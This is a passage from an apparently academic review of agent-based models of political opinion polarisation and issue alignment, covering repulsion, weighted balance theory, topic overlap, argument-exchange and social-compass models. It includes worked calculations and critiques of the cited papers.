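The difference in moves away was not statistically significant. But this is a weak test of the effect of hatred, because the treatment lowered the partner's average rating only from 60 to 57 out of 100, which is still friendlier than neutral. Real political opponents may dislike each other much more.

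Studies outside the laboratory give mixed evidence for repulsion, according to the review by Starnini and colleagues. In a 2018 experiment on Twitter, conservatives became more extreme after a bot showed them posts from the other side, as repulsion would predict. But in a 2024 British experiment, people who discussed immigration over Zoom in politically mixed groups became less hostile to the other side, while hostility and extreme opinions increased in like-minded groups. In another experiment, longer discussions about the redistribution of wealth brought opinions closer together. On Facebook and Instagram, showing users less content from like-minded sources did not make their attitudes less polarised, though this test took place around the 2020 American election, when the platforms had special measures against misinformation.

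In *Polarization on social media*, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024) measured how people's opinions respond to online content and used the results to set the parameters of an agent-based model. They found weak evidence of repulsion, and only when disagreement was very large. In the model with these measured values, less personalised content reduced polarisation. A model with strong repulsion would predict the opposite, because seeing more opposing content would drive people apart.

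Schweighofer and colleagues reply that Takács and colleagues tested only one issue at a time, whereas their model concerns people who disagree on several. The model supports this reply, because it predicts no repulsion between opponents on a single issue, who are already 180 degrees apart. Repulsion acts on the views that opponents still share, and participants who knew only one of a stranger's opinions could not discover any shared views. But the model also predicts no attraction in this case, yet many participants moved towards people on the other side.

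In a direct test, participants would first learn that someone rejects their views on several issues, and then that this person shares their view on another. Researchers would then check whether participants abandon the shared view. The experiment with party leaders comes closest, because voters can infer a leader's positions on many issues from the party label. But voters may also have inferred that their own party opposed the policy, and followed their party.

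Even if such a test found repulsion, the model would still require repulsion to begin at mild disagreement. At the start of the 28-issue run, only about 3 pairs in 1,000 are more than 120 degrees apart, which for equally strong opinions means disagreeing on more than 21 of the 28 issues. If repulsion required this much disagreement, almost no pairs would repel each other at the start. In the model, agents already move apart when they disagree on 15 issues and agree on 13, but none of these experiments has shown that people do so.

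## Emotional involvement and extreme opinions

In the model with repulsion, every agent has a fixed level of affective involvement, from 0 (indifferent to politics) to 1 (passionate about it). Schweighofer and colleagues took the idea from the political scientist Keith Poole. He noted that political elites have much more aligned opinions than the general public, and suspected that this was partly because elites are passionate about their beliefs. The simulations test whether such passion could help produce an ideological dimension.

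### Two roles for involvement

Psychologists have found that opinions with a strong emotional component are harder to change. The directional rotation model represents this by letting involvement set the threshold for influence, so raising involvement from 0.5 to 0.8 narrows an agent's confidence bound from 90 degrees to 36.

In the model with repulsion, involvement instead protects agents from noise:

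random turn = φ · ξ · (1 − involvement)

Here φ is the angle of the agent's opinion vector and ξ is a random number, usually between −0.2 and +0.2. A fully involved agent doesn't change its opinion at random, but when it meets another agent, its opinion vector turns just as far as an indifferent agent's would. So although the paper describes involvement as resistance to changing opinions, in this model involved agents resist only random changes, not the influence of other agents.

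The two roles have opposite effects when agents differ more in their involvement. Wider differences led to consensus in the directional model, but in the model with repulsion they can create an ideological dimension where there was none, because the most involved agents hold a steady direction.

### Varying involvement across the population

Schweighofer and colleagues drew each agent's involvement from a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. They varied the curve's centre and spread in steps of 0.1. For each combination, they ran ten simulations with 28 issues and 1,000,000 meetings, which is 800 per agent if there were 2,500 agents, as before.

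| Centre of the curve | Spread | Global alignment, A |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | About 0.85 |
| High | High | Above 0.6 |
| Low | Above 0.5 | High |
| Low | Below 0.5 | Close to its minimum |

The paper gives A as zero in the last case, though A's minimum with 28 issues is about 0.04. The change between the aligned and unaligned states was steep, and few settings fell in between.

According to the abstract, high involvement and large differences between agents both favour an ideological dimension. The results support the claim about involvement better than the claim about differences. More spread in the involvement distribution reduced alignment when the distribution's centre was high and increased it when the centre was low. But with a low centre, more spread also increased average involvement, because the distribution is cut off at 0 and can only widen upwards. With the centre at 0,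 raising the spread from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the average from 0.08 to 0.36. The sweep therefore doesn't separate the effect of differences between agents from the effect of average involvement.

Within a run, more involved agents also tended to lie closer to the main axis. This correlation disappeared in the unaligned state, which has no clear axis, and weakened when all agents had nearly the same involvement.

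### Why the transition is sharp

A calculation with two issues shows how noise can abruptly destroy an axis. Suppose noise turns each agent's opinion vector by a random angle with standard deviation s, whatever the agent's opinions. Let r be the average of cos(2θ), where θ is the angle between an agent's vector and some axis. Then r is 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions and 1 if they all point along the axis, in either direction.

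While r is small, a round of meetings in which agents turn by (π/8) sin(2Δφ) multiplies r by about 1.21, and noise multiplies it by exp(−2s²). The product is greater than 1 only if s is below 0.31 radians, or about 18 degrees. With less noise than this, a slight crowding along one axis grows, and the crowd then attracts other agents more strongly. With more noise, the crowding fades.

If indifferent agents had random turns of 30 degrees, for example, an axis would emerge once everyone's involvement exceeded about 0.4. An axis would also form if only about 41 per cent of agents were involved enough to have no noise, even if the others took a completely random direction after every meeting. With more issues, the initial pull towards any one axis is weaker, so less noise can prevent one from forming.

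### Disorder or consensus?

Schweighofer and colleagues say that in the runs with low involvement, noise destroys polarisation and produces consensus. In their conclusion, they call the same state "disorganized", which is a better description because the average similarity between agents stayed near 0.5 instead of rising towards 1.

The mistake affects what the model implies about politics. Noise brings people together in the directional model, but in the model with repulsion it leaves them disagreeing as much as they did at the start, though without stable allies or opponents.

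### A problem with the noise formula

The noise formula multiplies the angle φ, which depends on where the modeller starts measuring. With two issues, φ is the anticlockwise angle from the axis for supporting the first issue, so reordering the issues changes how steady agents' opinions are. If cannabis comes first, Anna, at (+0.8, +0.2), has an angle of 14 degrees and Ben, at (+0.2, −0.4), has an angle of 297 degrees. With no involvement, the standard deviation of the random turn is then about 3 degrees for Anna and 59 for Ben. If the wealth tax comes first, their angles are 76 and 153 degrees, and the standard deviations become about 15 and 31.

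Taken literally, the formula can produce agreement without any conversation. An agent at an angle of 0 never changes at random, while other agents keep moving until they are close to 0, where they almost stop. A typical agent with no involvement that started at 180 degrees would be within about 20 degrees of the cannabis axis after a hundred random changes. Some of the consensus that noise produced in the directional model may therefore be an artefact.

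The 28-issue runs didn't collapse this way, since the average similarity stayed near 0.5. The program probably applied noise differently there, but the equations define φ only for two issues. The exact transition point means little until someone repeats the sweep with random turns that don't depend on the starting axis. The existence of a transition is better supported, because the calculation with direction-free noise also gives one.

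### Letting opinions become stronger

Rotation cannot turn moderates into extremists, however emotionally involved they are. Weighted balance theory, published by Schweighofer and colleagues a few months before the rotation models, does not have this limit. It uses the same idea of balance, but gives feelings towards other people a strength as well as a sign, on the same scale from −1 to +1 as opinions.

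The theory needs a rule for combining two strengths into a third. If Anna doesn't care about an issue, Ben's opinion on it shouldn't affect how she feels about him, so a strength of zero must give zero. The result should also lie between the two strengths. Multiplication fails the second test, since 0.5 times 0.5 is only 0.25. The ordinary average fails the first. The geometric mean passes both, so the theory uses a signed version of it:

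S(x, y) = sign(xy) · √|xy|

When agent i hears agent j, the model makes two calculations. First, i forms an attitude Lᵢⱼ towards j by averaging S over all M issues, here indexed by k:

Lᵢⱼ = f[(1/M) Σₖ S(oᵢₖ, oⱼₖ)]

Here oᵢₖ is agent i's opinion on issue k. The function f can exaggerate the attitude; for now it leaves it unchanged. Second, i moves part of the way towards the opinions that would fit this attitude:

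oᵢₖ(t+1) = oᵢₖ(t) + α[S(oⱼₖ, Lᵢⱼ) − oᵢₖ(t)]

The number α sets how fast opinions change and was 0.4 in the main simulations. The model then adds a little noise to each opinion. Only i's opinions change, though j may hear i at another time.

Suppose Anna hears Ben's opinions. They agree on cannabis, which gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40, and disagree on the wealth tax, which gives −√(0.2 × 0.4) = −0.28. The average is 0.06, so she barely likes him. The opinions that fit such a weak attitude are (+0.11, −0.15), both much closer to neutral than Ben's. Without noise, Anna moves from (+0.8, +0.2) to (+0.52, +0.06). She now cares less about both issues because her attitude towards Ben is weak.

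According to the paper, attitudes change from positive to negative when opinion vectors are exactly 90 degrees apart, for any number of issues. This is true for two issues but not for three. Agents at (+0.5, +0.5, +0.8) and (+0.5, +0.5, −0.8) are 97 degrees apart, yet their attitude is slightly positive. Compared with the rotation model, the square root gives more weight to mild agreement on several issues and less to strong disagreement on one.

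### Evaluative extremeness

People often judge politicians more harshly or more warmly than their policies alone would suggest. Schweighofer and colleagues call this evaluative extremeness and represent it with

f(x) = sign(x) · |x|^(1 − e)

where e runs from 0, for no exaggeration, towards 1. At e = 0.5, an attitude of 0.16 becomes 0.40. It differs from affective involvement in the rotation models, which varies between agents and protects them from noise. Evaluative extremeness is the same for everyone and affects how agents feel about one another.

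The table shows what happens to Dora, a mild supporter of both policies at (+0.1, +0.1), when she hears the firmer supporter Emil or the mild opponent Faye.

| Dora hears | Attitude, e = 0 | Dora moves to | Attitude, e = 0.5 | Dora moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil (+0.3, +0.3) | +0.17 | (+0.15, +0.15) | +0.42 | (+0.20, +0.20) |
| Faye (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.10 | (+0.10, +0.10) | −0.32 | (+0.13, +0.13) |

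Without evaluative extremeness, Faye has no effect on Dora, because their disagreement already matches their mild dislike. With it, Dora dislikes Faye more than their opinions warrant, so she comes to disagree with her more. She also likes Emil so much that her attitude fits opinions of (+0.35, +0.35), which are stronger than his own. If Emil reacts to her in the same way, each keeps adopting stronger opinions than the other.

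More generally, suppose two agents agree completely and hold every opinion with strength x. Each then moves towards a strength of x^(1 − e/2), which is greater than x whenever e is above 0 and x is between 0 and 1. The result is the same if they disagree completely. Once a population has formed two opposed camps, every meeting, within or between camps, therefore makes opinions more extreme.

The theory is also more specific about repulsion. An agent moves away from someone it dislikes only if their disagreement is too small to match its dislike. On a single issue without evaluative extremeness, an agent at +0.1 who hears an opponent at −1 moves away, but an agent at +1 who hears an opponent at −0.1 becomes more moderate. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why experiments on repulsion have produced conflicting results. Another is that participants have little reason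 to dislike an experimenter or a stranger over one unemotional question. Even when Takács and colleagues tried to create dislike, they produced very little.

### Consensus or hyperpolarisation

Schweighofer and colleagues simulated 500 agents with random initial opinions and repeated each setting 100 times. In every run, the agents either all gathered at the neutral point or split into two camps that held opposite opinions of maximum strength on every issue.

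Without evaluative extremeness, the agents always reached neutral consensus. When there was no noise, even the smallest positive value of e produced hyperpolarisation, regardless of the number of issues. With noise, hyperpolarisation required a larger e, and the required value rose as issues were added. Near the boundary between the two outcomes, the same settings could lead to either one, depending on the starting opinions and on who met whom.

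Two runs with 12 issues and a little noise, one with e = 0.2 and the other with e = 0.3, ended differently. In both, opinions became much weaker over the first ten rounds (in each round, every agent hears one other agent). With this many issues, most opinion vectors start nearly at right angles, so most agents feel almost nothing about each other and, like Anna, lose interest. Meanwhile, the issues began to align. At e = 0.2, noise overcame this alignment and everyone stayed near neutral. At e = 0.3, the alignment kept growing until attitudes were strong enough to push opinions outwards, and the population was fully hyperpolarised by round 70.

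At round ten, someone measuring only the strength of opinions would have thought that both societies were becoming more moderate. The model therefore gives a testable prediction that issues begin to align before opinions become extreme.

Replacing evaluative extremeness with a bias towards liking people changes the result again:

f(x) = 2[(x + 1)/2]^(1 − p) − 1

With p = 0.5, an attitude of −0.5 becomes neutral and a neutral one rises to +0.41. If this bias is strong enough compared with the noise, all agents end up in the same corner. Similarly, juries and management teams often reach a shared position more extreme than their members' average initial view. The same theory thus produces a moderate consensus, an extreme consensus or two extreme camps, depending on how people turn agreement into liking.

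All these versions treat every issue as equally important. *When minor issues matter* (2026) drops this assumption in a related model with yes-or-no opinions, and finds that the outcome depends both on differences in importance and on the balance between attraction and repulsion.

### The test on American voters

Schweighofer and colleagues compared the theory's first step, from opinions to attitudes, with answers from the 2016 American National Election Study. Respondents gave their own views on six policies, said where they thought Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump stood, and rated each candidate from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). About 2,600 of the 4,270 respondents answered all the questions needed for either candidate.

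The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −1 to +1 and predicted each rating from the average of S, with no exaggeration. The prediction accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in ratings of Clinton and 46 per cent of the variation in ratings of Trump. Ratings of Clinton were more extreme than predicted in both directions, which is the evidence for evaluative extremeness. Ratings of Trump followed a similar S-shaped curve but were lower overall, probably because respondents disliked him for reasons other than policy. A simulation that used the Clinton curve as f ended in hyperpolarisation.

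These results support the theory less strongly than they seem to. Survey respondents may place a candidate they like closer to their own views than the candidate is, as directional theorists argued about the Norwegian data. Party loyalty could also explain both a person's policy views and a rating of 0 or 100. The simulation applies the curve to every meeting, but people may judge neighbours or colleagues differently from national candidates. Above all, the survey doesn't test the second step, in which people change their opinions to fit their feelings.

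### From two corners to a spectrum

Neutral consensus and a split into two extreme camps are both rare in real electorates. Many people are moderates whose opinions still fall roughly along a left–right line. Schweighofer and Garcia extended weighted balance theory to produce such a spectrum from opinions on any number of issues.

The new model mainly changes the link between disagreement and dislike. In the 2020 model, all agents had the same evaluative extremeness. According to Schweighofer's (2023) program description, *Weighted Balance Model of Issue Alignment and Polarization*, alignment and polarisation in the new model depend mainly on each agent's "equanimity parameter". Judging by its name, this parameter represents a person's ability to disagree with others without disliking them.

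In *Scientists ran a simulation on political polarization*, Schweighofer (2024) explains that agents always organised themselves along one dimension. They stayed near the centre if the link between disagreement and dislike was weak, and split into two opposed camps if it was strong. In the 2020 model, by contrast, weak exaggeration left all agents neutral, and no lasting axis formed. The later model therefore separates alignment from polarisation, with balance between opinions and feelings producing the axis and the intensity of those feelings spreading agents along it.

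Schweighofer concludes that more personal contact between people with different politics could reduce polarisation. That is plausible if contact weakens the link between disagreement and dislike, but the simulation assumes the strength of this link and cannot show what would change it. (Schweighofer and Garcia also fitted a version to American opinion data, after testing the theory on 44 years of surveys.)

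### Does involvement cause alignment?

In the rotation models, an agent's involvement never changes, so it can affect alignment but alignment cannot affect it. The correlation between the two in the simulations follows from this choice, because agents with less noise stay closer to the axis. A similar correlation among real people could arise in other ways. Someone whose opinions all match one party's may find elections more exciting because so much is at stake. Education or years of party membership could also increase both involvement and alignment.

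Weighted balance theory gives a reason to expect influence in the other direction, from alignment between issues to emotion, at least for feelings about other people. In a population whose opinions are all at −1 or +1 on 28 unrelated issues, agents agree on about half of them, and the average attitude between two agents has a strength of only 0.15 if attitudes are not exaggerated. If the issues are perfectly aligned, every attitude has a strength of 1. Alignment alone makes feelings almost seven times as strong, though no one's opinions have become more extreme. The stronger feelings then help maintain the alignment, so neither has to be the original cause.

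American surveys show both trends but do not clearly separate them. Starnini and colleagues report that issues have become steadily more aligned in the United States since the early 2000s, and that researchers disagree about why hostility between the parties has grown. Webster and Abramowitz attribute it mainly to people's increasingly divergent opinions. Fiorina and Abrams argue that ordinary Americans have sorted themselves into parties that match their views more than they have moved apart. Ojer and colleagues (2025) found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans on key issues had widened over 30 years, while opinions within each party had become more varied, especially among Democrats after 2010. These findings count against sorting as the main explanation.

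All of this concerns hostility between parties, which may rise without people becoming more interested in politics. Population trends also don't show which change came first in any one person. A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could check whether, among people who start out equally aligned, the more involved become more aligned by the next interview. It could also check whether, among equally involved people, the more aligned later become more involved. The rotation models predict the first result, and weighted balance theory is compatible with both.

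## Issues that share arguments

Repulsion can align opinions on unrelated issues, but many issues are connected because the same argument bears on more than one of them. Someone convinced that the state needs more revenue has a reason to support both a wealth tax and the legalisation of cannabis, which the state could then tax. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, built such connections into a model without repulsion, and two opposed camps still formed along a single axis.

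### Topic overlap as an angle

Baumann and colleagues let the axes for two issues, such as cannabis and the wealth tax, meet at any angle δ. They use the cosine of δ as the topic overlap, the degree to which an argument about one issue also bears on the other. The overlap is 0 at 90 degrees, as on an ordinary graph, 0.71 at 45 degrees, and 1 at 0 degrees, where the two issues are the same. Their example of a large overlap is the rights of same-sex couples and the rights of transgender people. Beyond 90 degrees the overlap is negative, so an argument for one policy counts against the other.

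If x is an agent's opinion on cannabis and y its opinion on the wealth tax, the opinions of agent i change at the rates

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ tanh(α[xⱼ + cos δ · yⱼ])

dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + K Σⱼ tanh(α[yⱼ + cos δ · xⱼ])

Each sum is over the agents j in contact with i at that moment. Opinions start out random and unrelated, on an unbounded scale.

The terms −xᵢ and −yᵢ make opinions fade. Without influence from others, an opinion would lose half its strength in about 0.7 units of time, and the simulation redraws everyone's contacts about 70 times in that period.

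Everything else comes from other agents. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and +1, so no speaker, however extreme, can push harder than K. α, which the paper calls controversialness, sets how strongly moderate opinions influence others. A speaker with an opinion of 0.2 exerts 54 per cent of the maximum push at α = 3, compared with 1 per cent at α = 0.05.

The push depends on the speaker's opinions, not the listener's. A firm supporter of legal cannabis who hears a mild supporter can therefore become firmer, whereas averaging would make her milder. Two people on opposite sides weaken each other's opinions.

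Because the issues overlap, a speaker's push on each issue depends on his opinions on both. Ben is at +0.2 on cannabis and −0.4 on the wealth tax. The table gives his push on any listener at α = 3, as a share of the maximum.

| | No overlap | Overlap of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Push on cannabis | +0.54 | −0.24 |
| Push on the wealth tax | −0.83 | −0.65 |

When the issues overlap, Ben turns his listeners against legal cannabis even though he mildly supports it, because his stronger opposition to the wealth tax now affects their opinions on both issues.

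The last part of the model is homophily. At each step a few agents become active, and each of them contacts m others. The chance of choosing another agent is inversely proportional to the distance between their opinions raised to the power β. At β = 3, an agent twice as far away is one eighth as likely to be chosen. There is no confidence bound, so agents with distant opinions sometimes meet. When agents met at random, they all drifted to the same extreme. Opposed camps appeared only once β exceeded 1, and they were still poorly defined at 1.25.

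### Leaving the neutral point

If opinions fade faster than contacts renew them, everyone ends up neutral. A short calculation shows when this stops happening. Near the neutral point, tanh(z) is almost equal to z. Suppose also that homophily is so strong that agents hear only people who share their opinions. An agent makes m⟨a⟩ contacts per step on average and receives as many, where ⟨a⟩ is the average chance of becoming active. For an agent with the same opinion on both issues (x = y), the equation becomes

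dx/dt = x · (−1 + 2Km⟨a⟩ · α[1 + cos δ])

The opinion grows if the bracket is positive, which requires α to exceed

α_c = 1 / (2Km⟨a⟩[1 + cos δ])

If 2Km⟨a⟩ = 1, the critical value is 1 for issues with no overlap and about 0.59 for issues at 45 degrees. Overlap makes consensus easier to break because the opinions reinforce each other. More frequent contact also lowers the critical value, so Baumann and colleagues suggest that even fairly uncontroversial issues could divide people on social media.

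For an agent on opposite sides of the two issues (x = −y), the factor is 1 − cos δ instead of 1 + cos δ. At δ = 45 degrees, the signal from such an agent is 0.29 times its opinion, compared with 1.71 times for an agent on the same side of both. Mixed positions therefore get much less support from the agents who share them.

The simulations had 1,000 agents and showed three regimes:

| Controversialness, α | Angle between issues | Final population | Correlation |
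|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90° | Everyone near neutral | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90° | Four camps, one in each corner | 0.02 |
| 3 | 45° | Two camps, for both or against both | About 1 |

The two-camp population is hyperpolarised because agents in this model can strengthen their opinions as well as align them. Controversialness can also differ between issues. When one issue had a controversialness of 0.05 and the other 3, the agents agreed on the first and split over the second.

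### A third issue that links two others

Baumann and colleagues also simulated three highly controversial issues. When none of the issues overlapped, the correlations between pairs stayed between 0.11 and 0.17. When they kept two issues at right angles but placed the third at 45 degrees to both, all three correlations rose to about 1, including the one between the two issues that did not overlap.

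This could explain correlations that look arbitrary in surveys, since the questionnaire may have left out the issue that links them. But the link in this run is as strong as it can be. An axis at 45 degrees to two perpendicular axes must lie in their plane, halfway between them, so the third issue is entirely a blend of the other two. The run doesn't show how weak the link could be and still produce the correlation.

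Weak links can also add up. If M issues all overlap equally, the equations give a critical controversialness of

α_c = 1 / (2Km⟨a⟩[1 + (M − 1)cos δ])

With 2Km⟨a⟩ = 1 and an overlap of 0.1, it falls from 0.91 for two issues to 0.27 for 28. (The paper's appendix gives a different formula, in which extra issues raise the threshold. The two agree only for M = 2.)

### The same influence on a fixed network

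Agents in that model keep choosing new contacts. *Ideological polarization in static networks* instead gives each of 10,000 agents a fixed set of contacts, ten on average. Each agent weights its contacts according to homophily, and its weights add up to 1.

Its simulations ended in one of four states. The agents could reach consensus, at either a neutral or an extreme position, or split over one issue while agreeing on the other. They could also spread across all four combinations of extreme opinions, or form two camps in which an agent's opinion on one issue predicted its opinion on the other.

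An extreme consensus on the same side of both issues is possible if K(1 + cos δ) is at least 1, which is the earlier condition with α = 1. Camps also need enough homophily, or their members drift towards the other side. When influence is strong and everyone is connected, two equal, aligned camps are stable if β is above 1, while four equal camps need a β of about 1.145 if the issues don't overlap and more if they do. Four camps are harder to keep apart because neighbouring camps agree on one issue, so they are closer and influence each other more.

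This closeness also moderates opinions. In populations that filled all four corners, opinions on each issue were milder than in populations split over that issue alone, because people who disagreed about one policy often agreed about the other and so could still persuade each other. An overlap of 0.1 was enough to remove the difference in the aligned populations, where people who disagreed on one issue also disagreed on the other.

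### Logical constraints

An older approach assumes that each person's opinion on one issue depends on their opinions on others. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, applied it to American opinion on the invasion of Iraq. As people stopped believing that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, they also stopped believing that the invasion was justified.

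In this model, agents average the opinions around them but never entirely let go of their starting opinions. A matrix C records how much each belief depends on the others:

xᵢ(t+1) = s · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ C xⱼ(t) + (1 − s) · xᵢ(0)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j (or to itself), and s is agent i's openness to influence. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) set out the mathematics and connected it to political scientist Philip Converse's definition of a belief system as ideas and attitudes held together by such dependencies.

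Suppose that agents take half their view of the invasion from their view of the weapons, while their view of the weapons does not depend on their view of the invasion. In each round, every agent gives 20 per cent of the weight to its starting opinions, 60 per cent to its current ones and 20 per cent to the average of a large population. If the two starting opinions are uncorrelated and equally spread out, their final correlation is 0.6, and disagreement about the weapons has halved. As with simple averaging on a fixed network, opinions become aligned without polarising, but here some disagreement remains because agents keep giving weight to their starting opinions.

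Using a single matrix for everyone means assuming that all people draw the same conclusions. *Consensus and Disagreement of Heterogeneous Belief Systems in Influence Networks* (2018) calls this restrictive and lets the matrix differ between agents, as does *Signed DeGroot-Friedkin Dynamics with Interdependent Topics* (2026). Separate matrices matter for issues such as nuclear power, which one person might support and another oppose out of the same concern for the environment.

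### Exchanging arguments

Banisch and Olbrich (2021), in *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment*, represent the arguments themselves. Each agent either accepts or rejects each of a list of factual beliefs. A table shared by all agents says whether a belief counts for an issue (+1), against it (−1) or neither (0). An agent's opinion on an issue is the sum of the entries for the beliefs it accepts. Here is an invented example:

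| Belief | Legal cannabis | Wealth tax |
|---|---|---|
| The state needs more revenue | +1 | +1 |
| State interference makes people worse off | +1 | −1 |
| Cannabis seriously damages health | −1 | 0 |
| A wealth tax would drive rich people abroad | 0 | −1 |

The table rules out some combinations of positions even before the agents interact. To reach +2 on cannabis, an agent must accept the first two beliefs, whose effects on the wealth tax cancel out. An agent at +2 on cannabis therefore cannot support the tax.

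At each step the program picks a speaker and a listener at random. If their opinions are close enough, the speaker reveals whether it accepts one randomly chosen belief, and the listener copies the answer. Suppose Dora accepts only the belief about interference, which puts her at (+1, −1), and Emil accepts only the one about revenue, which puts him at (+1, +1). If Emil tells her about revenue, Dora moves to (+2, 0). She now supports legal cannabis more strongly than either of them did before, because she has two reasons to. She has also dropped her opposition to the wealth tax, although the two might have been talking only about cannabis.

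Because of homophily, agents keep hearing arguments for their own side, and eventually the camps accept different facts. Agents can polarise without repulsion or bias in how they judge an argument. The single-issue version of this theory comes from Mäs and Flache. Banisch and Olbrich point out that it best suits the early stage of a debate, since people may already know all the arguments later.

### Is the alignment built in?

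In all three models, issues are connected by assumption, and opinions on them become correlated. In the two-issue model of Baumann and colleagues, opinions on the two issues don't align if the issues don't overlap. The starting opinions are unrelated, but the rule for influence favours some outcomes over others, unlike the rule in the model with repulsion.

Baumann and colleagues reply that a modest overlap between two issues can produce an almost perfect correlation, and that at α = 1 (with 2Km⟨a⟩ = 1) even the smallest overlap does so. They conclude that controversial issues align more easily than uncontroversial ones.

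Their simplified equations partly support this, because complete alignment occurs only between two values of controversialness. Agents leave the neutral point at the lower value, and camps with mixed positions can survive above the higher one. The next table gives both values.

| Overlap | Agents leave neutral above | Mixed camps can survive above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
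| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
| 0.71 | 0.59 | 6.8 |

With an overlap of 0.1, the window is narrow. At α = 3, mixed camps disappear only if the overlap exceeds about 0.48, an angle of 61 degrees, which is a substantial connection. This is because influence is capped. In a very heated debate, even the weakened signal from people with mixed positions produces nearly the maximum push, so the overlap hardly reduces it. Where a very small overlap is enough to remove mixed camps, opinions are also weak. At α = 1 and an overlap of 0.01, they settle at a strength of only about 0.17.

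The simplified equations may overestimate how easily mixed camps survive, because they assume that agents never hear anyone outside their own camp. In the full simulation at 45 degrees, mixed camps disappeared even though influence was just strong enough for them to survive according to the equations. Contact with other camps probably caused this. But 45 degrees is the only positive overlap for which the paper shows a full two-issue simulation.

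*Ideological polarization in static networks* provides a better test because it varies the overlap from 0 to 0.5. When β was below 1, even a very weak overlap replaced the four camps with two aligned ones, although many runs ended in consensus instead. When β was above 1, four camps survived small overlaps, and they survived larger ones as homophily increased. The amplification is therefore real, but it depends on people with mixed positions still hearing from the larger camps. Strong homophily keeps the camps apart and so protects the small ones from being absorbed.

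Measuring overlap independently would answer the objection more fully. If modellers choose the overlap to match the correlation in a survey, the model does not explain that correlation. Baumann and colleagues propose estimating overlap from large collections of news articles, by checking which issues share themes. Banisch and Olbrich note that researchers already use surveys and experiments to ask people how persuasive they find particular arguments, and the answers could supply the entries of their table.

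### Which positions go together

In the model with repulsion, the positions that end up in the same camp depend on chance. If topics overlap, the overlap usually determines which positions go together. When Baumann and colleagues changed the angle between two topics from 45 to 135 degrees, the correlation between opinions on them changed from about +1 to about −1. The camp an individual joins still depends on chance, but the combinations of positions are the same in every run.

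If shared arguments are responsible, similar combinations of positions should appear wherever people use the same arguments, whereas repulsion could produce combinations that differ between societies only because their histories differ. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the link between social and economic positions varies widely between countries. This is evidence against any overlap in arguments that is the same everywhere, but it doesn't rule out overlaps that depend on a country's own debates.

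Overlaps can also conflict. Suppose the wealth tax overlaps positively with both legal cannabis and nuclear power, but those two overlap negatively with each other. Whichever positions a person takes, at least one pair will go against its overlap. If the overlaps are equally strong, several combinations of positions fit equally well, and the arguments alone don't determine which one a person adopts.

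The invented table of beliefs shows how this happens in an ordinary debate. The need for revenue favours both policies, but dislike of state interference favours one and counts against the other. Whether the two issues appear to belong together depends on which argument people use more. Friedkin and colleagues add that a few people's arbitrary links between beliefs can spread until many hold them. In that case social influence produces the connection, and a model that takes the connection as given cannot explain how it arose.

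### How a divided population returns to consensus

The models so far start with unrelated opinions and ask how camps form. Ojer, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras (2022), in *Modeling Explosive Opinion Depolarization in Interdependent Topics*, start with the camps and ask how much social influence would dissolve them. They call their model the social compass because it describes an agent's opinions on two issues by a direction and a length. The length, ρ, is the agent's conviction and never changes. The direction, θ, changes at the rate

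dθᵢ/dt = ρᵢ sin(φᵢ − θᵢ) + (λ/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The first term pulls the agent back to its starting direction φᵢ, more strongly if its conviction is high. The second pulls it towards all N agents with strength λ. Consensus means that all agents point the same way. It is measured by r, the length of their average direction vector, which is 0 for evenly balanced camps and 1 for complete agreement.

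Camps begin to dissolve once λ passes a critical value. For balanced camps on two issues, the formula reduces to

λ_c = 1 / (A · ⟨1/ρ⟩)

where A is global alignment, calculated from directions alone, and ⟨1/ρ⟩ is the average of 1/ρ. If every agent has a conviction of 1, the critical value is 1 for two opposed camps and 2 for the four corners. An aligned population thus needs only half as much influence to start moving towards consensus.

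The two populations also change in different ways. These values of r come from solving the model's equilibrium equation:

| Influence, λ | Two camps | Four corners, starting divided | Four corners, starting in consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With two camps, agreement grows gradually as influence increases. With four corners, agreement r stays at 0 until influence λ reaches 2, then jumps to about 0.9. If influence then weakens, the consensus survives until λ falls to about 1.53. Between these two values of λ, whether a population is united or divided depends on its history. A campaign to bring people together might therefore appear useless for years and then succeed suddenly, and the consensus would survive some reduction in effort.

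Ojer and colleagues tested populations between these two cases by moving the four camps closer together in pairs. The jump disappears when the angle between the camps and the main axis falls below about 27 degrees. This corresponds to A = 0.8, or a correlation of 0.6 between two issues of equal variance. Large enough differences in conviction can also make the change gradual, even for unrelated opinions.

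The consensus is strange because it is a combination of views that nobody held at the start. Agents cannot lose conviction, so they cannot meet in the middle by becoming moderate. Instead, the camp that supports both policies, at (+1, +1), and the camp that opposes both, at (−1, −1), each turn through a right angle and meet at (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), where everyone supports one policy and opposes the other. Real opponents seem more likely to compromise by softening their positions, and a model that allowed this might have a different threshold.

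Sampson and Restrepo (2026), in *Low-dimensional Dynamics of the Social Compass Model*, showed that although the threshold depends only on ⟨1/ρ⟩, the speed of the change beyond it depends on the whole distribution of convictions. For example, the threshold is 1 both in a population of two camps where everyone has a conviction of 1 and in another where 9 per cent have a conviction of 0.1 and the rest 9.1. By their formula, at λ = 1.5 a small movement towards consensus doubles every 1.4 units of time in the first population and every 12 in the second.

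*Social Network Heterogeneity Promotes Depolarization of Multidimensional Correlated Opinions* (Ojer, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras, 2023) extends the model to more issues and to social networks. For unrelated opinions on D issues, the threshold is D/(D − 1). The change is sudden for two to four issues and gradual for five or more. As the number of issues grows, the threshold approaches 1, the value for two aligned camps, so the advantage of alignment almost disappears.

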